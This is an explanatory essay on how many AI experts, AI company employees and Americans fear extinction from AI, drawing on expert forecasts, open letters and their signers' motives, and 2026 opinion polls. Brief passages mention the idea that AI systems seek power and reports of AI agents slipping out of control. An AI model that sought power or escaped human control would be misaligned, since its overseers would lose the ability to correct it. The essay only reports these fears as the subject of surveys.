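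The institute asked the panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The experts gave level 8 the highest probability, at 35 percent. They gave 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The change was real but small, and about three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

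A level 10 change could be wonderful or fatal, so these figures reveal little about fear. The panel's other answers are more hopeful than the signed statements might suggest. Among the experts, 57.5 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 percent of the public. This round of questions did not cover extinction.

The institute asked the LEAP panel for the chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert put the chance of such agreement at 80 percent and, if it happened, expected it by 2050. Because the question was about agreement, someone who thought that AGI would arrive in 2045 but that experts would argue about it for another ten years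 would have to give a date later than 2045.

The Forecasting Research Institute earlier reported answers to this kind of question as direct predictions about AI, when people had predicted what the panel would say. After readers criticised the description, the institute corrected both its report and *Introducing LEAP*.

The panel may also be underestimating the speed of progress. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with an 80 percent success rate, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

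Employees of AI companies expect much faster change than the public does. Anthropic asked its staff and American adults largely the same questions for *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026). Among the staff, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5 percent of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current job by then.

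The survey took place in August 2026 and reached 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Based on the LinkedIn headcount, those employees make up about 24 percent of Anthropic's staff, more than twice the share who had signed the statement on pacing a few weeks earlier. This fits the general pattern that more people will answer questions than sign a statement. The survey still lacks the views of about three quarters of the staff, and employees who are excited about AI may have been the most eager to reply.

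The two groups mostly agreed about what AI could already do and differed mainly about its future. Staff use AI more intensively and may know about systems the public has not seen, but they have also staked their careers on rapid progress. The questions dealt with work and the economy, and someone who expects AI to make great discoveries by 2030 may be delighted or terrified. The survey therefore supports one premise of the argument about existential risk, that AI will soon become far more capable, but does not measure how many employees accept the conclusion.

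### The experts who disagree

Statements about extinction have made the worried experts well known, and no list of comparable size exists for those who think the warning is wrong. People seldom organise a letter to say that something probably won't happen, so the difference in signatures is a poor guide to how many experts hold each view.

Among the dissenters, Yann LeCun, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the danger is overstated, while Gebru objects mainly that the warning distracts from present harms. Her concern has some support among other researchers. In the AI Impacts survey, more people worried about the spread of false information, for instance through deepfakes, than about any other scenario. About 86 percent thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

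Experts who believe AI is dangerous may still oppose a halt to research. In early 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. About 70 percent opposed halting research on AGI until people could fully control it. Full control is a demanding standard, and some of those opposed might have accepted a milder condition. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the thousands of researchers who signed the pause letter, or the famous ones who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, speak for their profession.

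One explanation for the disagreement is that many AI experts have never studied the argument for extinction. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea, central to Carlsmith's argument, that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to seek power. The experts who knew least about such ideas also tended to worry least. Even so, 78 percent of those surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

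Safety researchers can read this as evidence that their colleagues would worry more if they knew the argument. A sceptic can answer that people learn the vocabulary of AI safety because they are already worried. Field's survey cannot show which explanation is right, because it measured knowledge and worry at the same time. Somebody would have to teach the argument to a random group of researchers and see whether their risk estimates rose.

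## What a signature reveals about the person who signs

The list of researchers who signed a warning about AI is often a poor guide to which researchers think AI may kill everyone. Many early signers of the 2023 pause letter were worried about something other than extinction, and some people who do fear extinction have refused to sign statements about it.

### Why people signed the pause letter

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signers of the pause letter why they had signed it, and wrote up the answers in a course paper, *Why They're Worried*. They emailed the first hundred signers with public addresses and nearly every early signer connected with MIT, because those signers seemed more likely to reply. They sent 143 emails, received 37 responses and spoke to 21 signers.

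Almost nobody had signed hoping for a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but expected the famous names to attract attention. One anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter.

Most of these signatories wanted to send a message to developers, regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted regulators to act and doubted that a thousand signatures would achieve anything by themselves.

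Most of those interviewed brought up job losses. Others talked about false information, scams that use cloned voices, emotional attachment to chatbots, weapons and the growing power of a few companies. Winfield was angry about the treatment of the low-paid workers who screen disturbing posts for technology companies. Only a few shared the letter's focus on existential risk, including the software researcher James Koppel, who argued that even a 1 percent chance of extinction would be reason enough not to build powerful AI. In his Wired report on the study, Will Knight wrote that "relatively few were actually worried about AI posing a looming threat to humanity" (quoted in MIT News).

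Struckman and Kupiec's study cannot show what percentage of all 31,810 signers were afraid of extinction. They do not give an exact number for "a few", and three quarters of the people they emailed did not take part. The Future of Life Institute had also personally approached hundreds of experts before it published the letter. People who read about it in a newspaper and went looking for the form may have been more or less afraid of extinction than these experts.

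The study also measured what worried the signers most, which is different from what they thought possible. Vardi said doomsday was "not upon us", but he declined to say whether it was coming. The written questionnaires included questions on whether a moratorium was necessary and whether AI would do more good than harm, but none on how likely extinction was. Someone who spent the whole interview talking about job losses might still have put the chance of extinction at 5 percent, the median answer in the AI Impacts survey that autumn.

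The signers agreed that companies were developing AI too fast. Their signatures on the pause letter were good evidence of that unease but poor evidence that they feared extinction.

For later statements, the main evidence about signers' motives is what they chose to say in public. Prince Harry, who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, said that AI should "serve humanity, not replace it", according to the Future of Life Institute. Nate Soares of MIRI, who also signed, called the race to superintelligence suicidal. Prince Harry's remark could be about jobs or human dignity, while Soares's is plainly about survival.

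Most signers leave no explanation. Only 70 of the 1,134 people on the first day's list for *Pacing the Frontier*, the 2026 statement by AI company employees, added a public comment. For the other 94 percent, readers have at most a name and a job.

### Worried people who did not sign

The absence of Geoffrey Hinton's signature from the pause letter was misleading about his views. When he left Google in May 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that he thought companies should not scale up their systems further until they understood whether they could control them. He had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly while he worked there. By the end of that month, two months after the pause letter, he had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction.

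Survey results suggest that there are thousands of less famous researchers like him. AI Impacts invited about 18,500 researchers to take its 2023 survey. Even if only 23 percent of them, the low figure in the earlier example of nonresponse bias, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, that would be more than 4,000 researchers, compared with the hundreds of experts who signed the extinction statement. The share may have risen since. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers in which over half gave a chance of at least 10 percent.

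Some of these people disagree with the remedy. In 2025 Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, described the AI safety community as split into two camps. One wants to "race to superintelligence safely", because its members think somebody will build it anyway and would prefer that their own company or country did. The other doesn't want anyone to race. Members of both camps signed the 2023 sentence on extinction, which proposed no remedy. Tegmark says he then invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign the Statement on Superintelligence, and none did.

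Tegmark's division leaves some people out. One critic wanted governments to try hard for worldwide coordination, but also wanted safety research in case they failed, and did not think a fairly responsible company should stop on its own. Still, Tegmark is right that a person can fear extinction and oppose a prohibition, so a missing signature on the 2025 statement may reflect a view about policy rather than about danger.

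An OpenAI employee who declined to sign objected on more practical grounds, arguing that nobody has an agreed definition of superintelligence or a way to separate work on it from work on AI in general. A law based on the statement might also drive companies or countries to develop AI in secret. Tegmark answers that people called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". According to thezvi, Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who also opposed the statement, replied that limits on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Tegmark is right that a movement can agree on a goal before lawyers draft anything, but without an agreed definition, two signers may later find they were asking for different laws.

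Details of wording also put people off, sometimes for opposite reasons. One person who had signed the 2023 sentence liked the 2025 statement's condition of scientific consensus but refused to sign because it also required public support, and he distrusted polls and referendums as a way of making critical decisions. Another hesitated because the conditions seemed to allow superintelligence eventually, and signed only after deciding he technically agreed with the text. Ball said he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. This surprised the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who had assumed the conditions were a concession to people like Ball.

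Other campaigners had privately circulated their own statement supporting a ban among safety researchers. Some researchers declined to sign even though they agreed with it. They preferred their own wording, wanted it to mention another concern, or did not consider themselves experts. Some thought that researchers should stick to facts and leave policy to others, or save their political influence until after a catastrophe. One critic told the organisers that they should have first asked researchers what they would be willing to sign, and then written the text.

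Employees may also fear for their careers. Tegmark reported that someone at a top AI company would have signed the 2025 statement but worried about the professional consequences. The OpenAI employee, by contrast, urged colleagues who agreed with the statement to sign it. He knew of nobody at the company who had faced pressure for supporting an earlier petition for a Californian AI safety bill. But in 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

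The share of signers who stay anonymous roughly indicates how risky signing feels. In 2026, more than 450 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting limits on the military use of AI, and about half withheld their names, according to Engadget. On the first day of *Pacing the Frontier*, 24 percent of signers withheld theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed that statement, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The difference is consistent with people signing more openly when their employer agrees. But the letters' different subjects could also explain it, as could company culture, since almost 400 of the military letter's signers worked at Google.

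Some people distrust the organisers or the other signers. One signer of the 2025 statement received an email the next day with a slogan about taking the future back from Big Tech, and thought it would put off undecided people at large technology companies. Others worry about how opponents will use a statement. thezvi thought the pause letter seemed deeply flawed and declined to sign it, but signed the statements on extinction and superintelligence. thezvi thinks opponents have spent years using the letter to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, including people who never wanted a pause.

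Finally, many people never get the chance to sign or refuse. Organisers approach well-known experts personally, but a junior researcher may first hear of a statement after the news coverage has ended. One reader could not load the 2025 statement's website on two consecutive days.

Nobody has surveyed a representative group of non-signers to find out which of these reasons is most common. In public discussions, people mostly mention wording and policy. But someone who stays silent out of fear for their job is unlikely to say so, so career worries are probably more common than those discussions indicate.

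### Ten worried people in one office

The organisers of the 2023 and 2025 statements both said they wanted to create common knowledge of experts' concerns. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people can find it "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, described the statement as a "coming out" for some industry leaders, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. He said even people in AI wrongly believed only a handful of their colleagues were so worried.

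A public list of signatories can change what people dare to say without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose ten people work at a small software company, and each privately thinks nobody should build superintelligence yet. None of them has ever mentioned it, so each assumes the other nine are not worried. Each would raise the subject at the weekly meeting if they expected at least three colleagues to back them up. Nobody expects that, so nobody speaks, and each takes the silence as further evidence that the others are not worried.

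Their manager then runs an anonymous survey, which finds that all ten are worried, and emails the result to each person separately. Priya now knows that her colleagues agree with her, but not that they received the same email. As far as she can tell, each of them still feels alone and will keep quiet, so she keeps quiet too. The other nine reason in the same way.

Later, somebody pins up a statement with all ten names in the office kitchen, and everyone sees the others reading it. Priya now knows that her colleagues agree with her, that they know she agrees with them, and that they know she knows it. She can expect support, so she speaks at the next meeting, and others join in. All ten still hold the same opinion about superintelligence, but they have changed their minds about what would happen if they spoke.

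Signatures can be hard to collect because some people won't sign until others have. Suppose ten people in an office sign one at a time on a sheet that everybody can see. Anna will sign whatever the others do. Ben will sign once there is one name, Chloe once there are two, and so on up to the tenth person, who needs to see nine. All ten eventually sign. But if Ben needs to see two names instead of one, only Anna signs. The total falls from ten to one because one person is slightly less willing to sign early, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

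Organisers can avoid this problem by collecting names privately and publishing them together, as the Future of Life Institute did with the first signers of the pause letter. They can also use an assurance contract, a pledge that binds only if enough other people make it. Tegmark offered one to company employees in 2025, inviting them to tell him privately that they would sign if five or ten colleagues did. In the office, a promise to publish the list only if all ten people sign would satisfy everyone, including Ben, who is more cautious.

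The signers of the 2026 letter on military AI used similar reasoning. They accused the American government of trying to make each company fear that the other would give in. This strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", they wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

It is harder to show whether the big statements made people more willing to speak. According to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"*, Tegmark considers the pause letter a success because it helped make the worry mainstream, even though no pause followed. But GPT-4 came out the same month as the letter, and more people might have spoken up anyway. There is better evidence that signature lists change what people believe about each other. *Pacing the Frontier* made thezvi noticeably more hopeful, partly because it showed that such a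 statement could attract so much support. Kokotajlo also became more optimistic after it appeared.

Readers can also infer too much from a list of signatures. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, signed *Pacing the Frontier* and said he was glad that "this is consensus across labs". Only about one in 20 employees at the three main companies had signed. Many of the others may agree with him, but the list doesn't show whether they do.

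### What a vaguer text gains and loses

An organiser who wants more names can write a text that more people agree with, but each signature then reveals less. Suppose there are 1,000 AI researchers: 100 fear extinction and want all AI development to stop, 300 fear extinction but don't want it to stop, 400 worry only about other harms, and 200 aren't worried. Everyone signs every statement they agree with.

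| Statement | Signers | Share of signers who fear extinction | Share of non-signers who fear extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop AI development now to prevent extinction" | 100 | 100% | 33% |
| "Preventing extinction from AI should be a priority" | 400 | 100% | 0% |
| "AI could do serious harm" | 800 | 50% | 0% |
| "AI should benefit everyone" | 1,000 | 40% | No non-signers |

Everyone who signs the first statement fears extinction, but it misses three quarters of the people who do. The third attracts eight times as many signatures as the first, and half of them come from people who don't fear extinction. Everybody signs the fourth, so we can't learn anything about a person from their signature on it. The second works best for finding out who fears extinction, but it doesn't show what they want done.

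The 2023 sentence on extinction closely resembles that second statement. TechYes quoted Hendrycks as saying that his organisation had avoided "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because a long list "dilutes the message". On the day the sentence came out, Meyer (2023) noted that it had attracted many leading figures who had not signed the pause letter. By keeping the text short, the organisers gave up any evidence about which policies the signers supported.

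*Pacing the Frontier* made its proposal in deliberately flexible language. Soares would have preferred it to say that society "may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". thezvi agreed with his version but thought that many fewer people would have signed a statement containing the word "stop", and that the organisers had gone as far as they could without losing support. This is a guess, since nobody tested different wordings on different employees to compare how many signed.

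Ball objected to the Statement on Superintelligence in 2025. By the following summer he was working for OpenAI, and he signed *Pacing the Frontier*. He wrote that he didn't know whether or when it might be necessary to slow AI down, but that the world needed a plan for doing so. His colleague Micah Carroll also signed, and his signature counted the same as Ball's, but he wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development.

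## What surveys find about public concern

Surveys should be the best way to find out how many people fear that AI could end humanity, because pollsters can choose whom to ask, whereas a petition's total leaves out everyone who never saw it. Estimates from recent surveys of Americans range from 24 to 73 percent. Much of the difference comes from the questions, because some pollsters ask people to think of dangers themselves, while others name AI and ask how worried they are.

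### Samples and margins of error

The more reliable surveys choose people at random. Quinnipiac University calls randomly generated phone numbers, and the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, surveys a panel recruited at random, mostly by mail. Other pollsters use opt-in panels, which anyone can join. In one opt-in poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3 percent when Pew put the same question to its own panel. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys with random samples and excludes opt-in polls.

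Careless answers distort survey results most when few people hold the opinion being measured. If one respondent in ten picks "likely" or "unlikely" at random, those people add about five percentage points to the share who call extinction likely, even if nobody else gives that answer.

A random sample can still differ from the population by chance. If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen people give some answer, the margin of error is

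*m* = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*).

For 1,004 people and a *p* of one half, this gives 3.1 percentage points. The Future of Life Institute reported 4.7 points for a poll of that size in February 2026, because it had weighted the answers. Weighting means counting some people's answers more heavily so that the sample matches the electorate in age, education and so on. The result then depends more on fewer people, and an unweighted random sample of about 435 would have the same 4.7-point margin. The margin covers only chance in the choice of people, not errors caused by the wording of a question.

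### Extinction, with and without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group interested in public awareness of these risks, asks people to list, in order of probability, three events "that you believe could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". The question does not mention AI. Anyone who lists AI, robots or computers counts as aware of the risk, but "technology" is too vague to count. Otto, who reported the results for the group, surveyed 300 American adults through Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. The share who named AI was 7 percent in December 2022, 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024 and 24 percent in the latest survey.

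The latest figure represents about 72 people. If the sample were random, its margin of error would be about five points, and the rise since 2024 would be too large to explain by chance. But Prolific's members are volunteers, and Otto noticed that some of them contradicted themselves or did not take the questions seriously. Otto therefore doesn't consider the 24 percent very meaningful by itself but trusts the upward trend. Trusting the trend is reasonable if careless answers were about equally common each time.

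Respondents can also name AI without being afraid of it. Someone who lists it third, after nuclear war and an asteroid, may think all three are very unlikely.

In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), the American magazine The Argument reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, in which 27 percent thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. This is a much stronger claim than that AI is one possible cause of extinction, yet slightly more people accepted it than named AI unprompted in Otto's survey. Mentioning AI in the question probably made the difference, since many people who would never bring it up can still form an opinion when asked.

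The online polling firm YouGov found that a quarter of Americans thought climate change was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction, nearly the same share as for AI. Some people may think both threats are likely to do so. Others may be pessimistic about the future in general, or choose the most dramatic answer to show that they care about an issue. A pollster could test this by asking the same people about several causes of extinction, including a far-fetched one.

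The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30. Its question was "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Among American adults, 73 percent were either very concerned (38 percent) or somewhat concerned (35 percent). Another 14 percent were not so concerned, and 11 percent were not concerned at all.

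The words "could potentially" make it easy to express concern. A person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can be somewhat concerned because the loss would be so great. Roser takes the 73 percent to be people who believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. This is a fair reading, but the group includes people who think the risk is tiny.

In March 2026, YouGov asked how concerned people were that a technology "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". 41 percent were very or somewhat concerned, and 45 percent were not. Because AI is a technology, anyone who fears extinction from AI should also fear extinction from technology. The share should therefore have been at least as high as Quinnipiac's, but it was 32 points lower. The word "will" may have put people off, and some may not have thought of AI. The wording may not explain the whole difference,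 though, because Quinnipiac polled by telephone and did so half a year later, after much-publicised warnings about AI agents that had slipped out of control.

Other September polls gave figures between these two. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Two days later, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported that most Americans in a Politico poll thought AI could destroy humanity.

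| What the pollster measured | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Naming AI among three possible causes of extinction | 24% | Otto |
| Believing that extinction because of AI is likely | 27% | The Argument |
| Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% | YouGov |
| Fear that AI could end humanity | 63% | Common Dreams |
| Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

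Someone could give several of these answers without changing their mind. Suppose that Ruth, the bus driver in Leeds, thinks there is a 2 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. When a pollster asks her for three causes of extinction, she names nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change. She tells a second pollster that extinction from AI is unlikely, and a third that she is somewhat concerned about it. A campaigner could cite her last answer, and a sceptic could cite the other two.

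The September polls support the claim that most Americans take the possibility seriously. The claim that about a quarter expect extinction from AI depends on a single question from The Argument, and the 73 percent figure measures something different.

Many of the people who worry about human survival may be thinking of humans misusing AI rather than AI escaping control. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September 2026, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

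### Is AI developing too fast?

Survey results are much more consistent on the speed of AI development. The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 randomly recruited adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, 27 percent thought the speed was about right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow. The margin of error was 2.9 points.

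Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found almost the same share, 63 percent, in February. Pew also let people answer "not sure", and 16 percent did, while only 19 percent chose "about right" and 2 percent "too slowly". The two polls together suggest that unsure people tend to choose "about right" or "too slowly" if they have to pick a side. If so, leaving out "not sure" barely inflates the share who think AI is moving too fast. However, opinions may also have changed in the seven months between the polls.

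YouGov (2026) found in early May that 71 percent thought AI was moving "too fast". The lowest share was half of voters, in a September poll that Gold (2026) reported for the news site Semafor in *The public wants a say in AI development*. In all these polls, at least half thought AI was moving too fast, and in the three that reported "too slowly", hardly anyone chose it.

People can think AI is moving too fast for reasons that have little to do with extinction. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, named job losses, including his own, as his main concern. He could picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator* and said he didn't know where AI would end up. A pollster who asked only about speed would not learn which of these worries mattered more to him.

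### Support for a pause or a prohibition

Campaigners pay for some of the polls on whether the public supports their demands. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults for the launch of the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It reported that 64 percent opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that 73 percent wanted robust regulation of AI.

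The Future of Life Institute asked again in February 2026, in an online survey of 1,004 likely voters. Its *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reported that 69 percent agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be developed safely and controllably. Nine percent disagreed, and 22 percent took neither side. The 69 percent figure is five points higher than in 2025, but this does not show that support grew, because likely voters differ from adults in general and the margin of error was 4.7 points.

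In September 2026, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress found that 68% of US voters backed Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 2026). Few voters have read such a bill, so their answers depend heavily on how the pollster describes it. A summary that mentioned only the danger would probably win more support than one that also mentioned the drawbacks of a pause or competition with China.

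The Future of Life Institute's February poll also included a question that was especially easy to agree with. It asked people to choose between two visions of AI. In the first, AI serves people, humans stay in charge, children and privacy are protected, no small group gains too much power, and companies answer for the harm they cause. In the second, AI progresses fast, the government avoids heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and testing, and markets decide what works. The first vision was preferred by 80 percent and the second by 10 percent.

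The institute called this "a clear public mandate", but the first vision combines at least five popular aims, so a parent who cares only about protecting children would choose it, as would a shopkeeper who cares only about privacy. The second vision is close to what some AI companies want, but few people would describe their own hopes in those words. A technology company could easily write a pair that leaned the other way, asking people to choose between new medicines with sensible rules and a government halt to research.

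Questions that ask whether people agree with a statement are also prone to acquiescence bias, the tendency of respondents to agree with whatever statement they are given, some out of politeness and others to finish quickly. The institute's summary gives results for nearly twenty principles of this kind, all worded so that agreeing meant supporting the institute's position. Between 69 and 85 percent of respondents agreed with each principle, and the prohibition on superintelligence had the lowest share.

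Suppose that a share *c* of respondents would agree with any statement, and that a share *a* of the rest really agree with this one. The pollster then finds that the share who agree is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*.

Acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with any statement in a survey, may have raised the 69 percent support for a prohibition by several points, but it is unlikely to have created the whole majority. If one in ten respondents would agree with anything, support among the rest would be about 66 percent. It would fall to half only if 38 percent of respondents agreed with everything.

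The best way to measure the effect of wording is a randomised experiment like the one in AI Impacts' survey of researchers. Pew Research Center (2026) takes a simpler precaution. It asks whether AI makes people more excited than concerned or more concerned than excited, and varies the order of those two answers between respondents. This balances out the effect of order, but it can't show how people would answer a differently worded question.

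Support for AI safety rules is not limited to polls run by campaigners. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 72 percent agreed that independent safety standards and rigorous oversight should govern AI development. Quinnipiac University Poll, which is not campaigning for a prohibition, found that 86 percent supported making companies meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and that 9 percent were opposed. Quinnipiac found more support than the institute did, even though its question mentioned a drawback.

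Support for stopping is less certain. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do, 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans preferred slowing development to stopping it. Someone who would rather slow down may still say yes to a pause if the only other answer is no. The results near 70 percent are good evidence that most voters would accept a pause or a conditional prohibition, but they don't show that most voters would choose one over milder measures.

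### How important people think AI is

People can support a policy without caring much about it. The polling firm Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without giving them a list. Gallup (2026) has no separate category for AI, so the closest is "advancement of computers/technology". In the monthly results for January to July 2026, this category reached 1 percent in April and was otherwise below half a percent, which is equivalent to six people in the July survey of 1,200 adults.

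By comparison, 28 percent named the government or poor leadership in July, 12 percent immigration and 11 percent the cost of living. A few people with AI in mind may be counted in other categories. Gallup would presumably record someone who feared losing a job to AI under unemployment, but only 1 percent named that. Only 1 percent named the environment, pollution or climate change, so an issue can be the subject of large campaigns and still rank very low on this question.

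The Argument's poll allowed voters to choose two top issues, and 6 percent included AI. While 25 percent of voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not put AI in their top two, only about 2 percent thought it was likely and did. That is roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction, compared with about one in 18 of all other voters. People who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a leading political issue, and because the figures are rounded, the two groups could be equally likely to do so.

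A voter who can't pay this month's rent may rank that first and still care about human survival, so the magazine's headline claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far. Voters may also think that no politician can do anything about AI. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, suggests that the danger stays theoretical for people who have not seen any effect on their own lives. He compares this to abortion, where polls did not show how badly ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it.

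Answers about jobs fit Jain's explanation, because many people apparently expect AI to put others, rather than themselves, out of work. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities. But the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 citizens at around the same time and found that only 41 percent of those with jobs were worried about losing their own job or some of their hours to AI.

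Extinction also worries fewer people than more familiar harms. In the YouGov survey where 41 percent feared that a technology would end the human race, 84 percent were concerned about its effect on misinformation, 83 percent about privacy, 79 percent about children's development and 76 percent about government surveillance. YouGov asked about technology in general, but its ranking is consistent with the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which extinction came last of six themes.

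The AP-NORC poll seems to contradict this. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. But "human control" can mean anything from stopping AI from taking over to letting a doctor overrule a computer. Respondents could also call every goal important, whereas Gallup's respondents have to name a problem themselves. The AP-NORC result suggests that keeping control of AI would be popular, but not that voters would punish a government for failing to do so.

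### What changed in 2026

Surveys disagree on whether Americans became more worried in 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 how the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
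| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time ChatGPT became popular and prominent scientists began to warn about extinction. The figures have barely changed since. The 2021 question described AI slightly differently, so comparisons with that year are less exact.

Other pollsters found a clear rise in concern more recently. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported on Quinnipiac's March poll, in which 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than in April 2025. The share had levelled off by September, when it was 53 percent. Semafor reported that nearly four in ten adults in a survey by Gallup and Bentley University thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year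 earlier. Attitudes in that survey had improved in the previous two years.

These results can be consistent with Pew's. Pew's question is good for counting how many people are more concerned than excited, but it can miss a change in how strongly they feel. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times. Pew also offers a middle answer, which people can choose if they see both large benefits and large harms.

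By July, Gallup's monthly poll had found no lasting rise in the share of respondents who named AI as the country's most important problem. The published results stop before September, when researchers at AI companies warned publicly about extinction and some of the companies' leaders called for a slowdown. These figures therefore don't show whether AI became more important to voters that autumn.

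### Parties and age groups

The gap between Democrats and Republicans seems to have widened during the year. In YouGov's poll of late May and early June, majorities of both parties, and a smaller majority of independents, thought AI was advancing too quickly. The gap between the parties was much larger in AP-NORC's late September poll. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap that month when it asked whether the risks of AI were very serious.

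| Question | Date in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov) | May–June | 71% | 66% |
| More concerned than excited (Pew, in Roser) | June | 56% | 49% |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | September | 53% | 29% |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | September | 76% | 54% |

The pollsters used different questions and methods, so the table does not show a reliable trend. But the direction is plausible, because President Trump had opposed slowing AI down for fear that China would gain an advantage. Republicans may have moved towards his position, and Democrats away from it. Anton Leicht fears that AI regulation will become partisan in this way, with voters simply following their party.

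Concern about AI has not yet fully split along party lines. More than half of Republicans still thought AI was developing too fast, and similar shares of both parties wanted the government to keep it under human control. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 73 percent of Trump voters and 89 percent of Harris voters chose the vision of AI with strong human control. AP-NORC found that 23 percent of respondents trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

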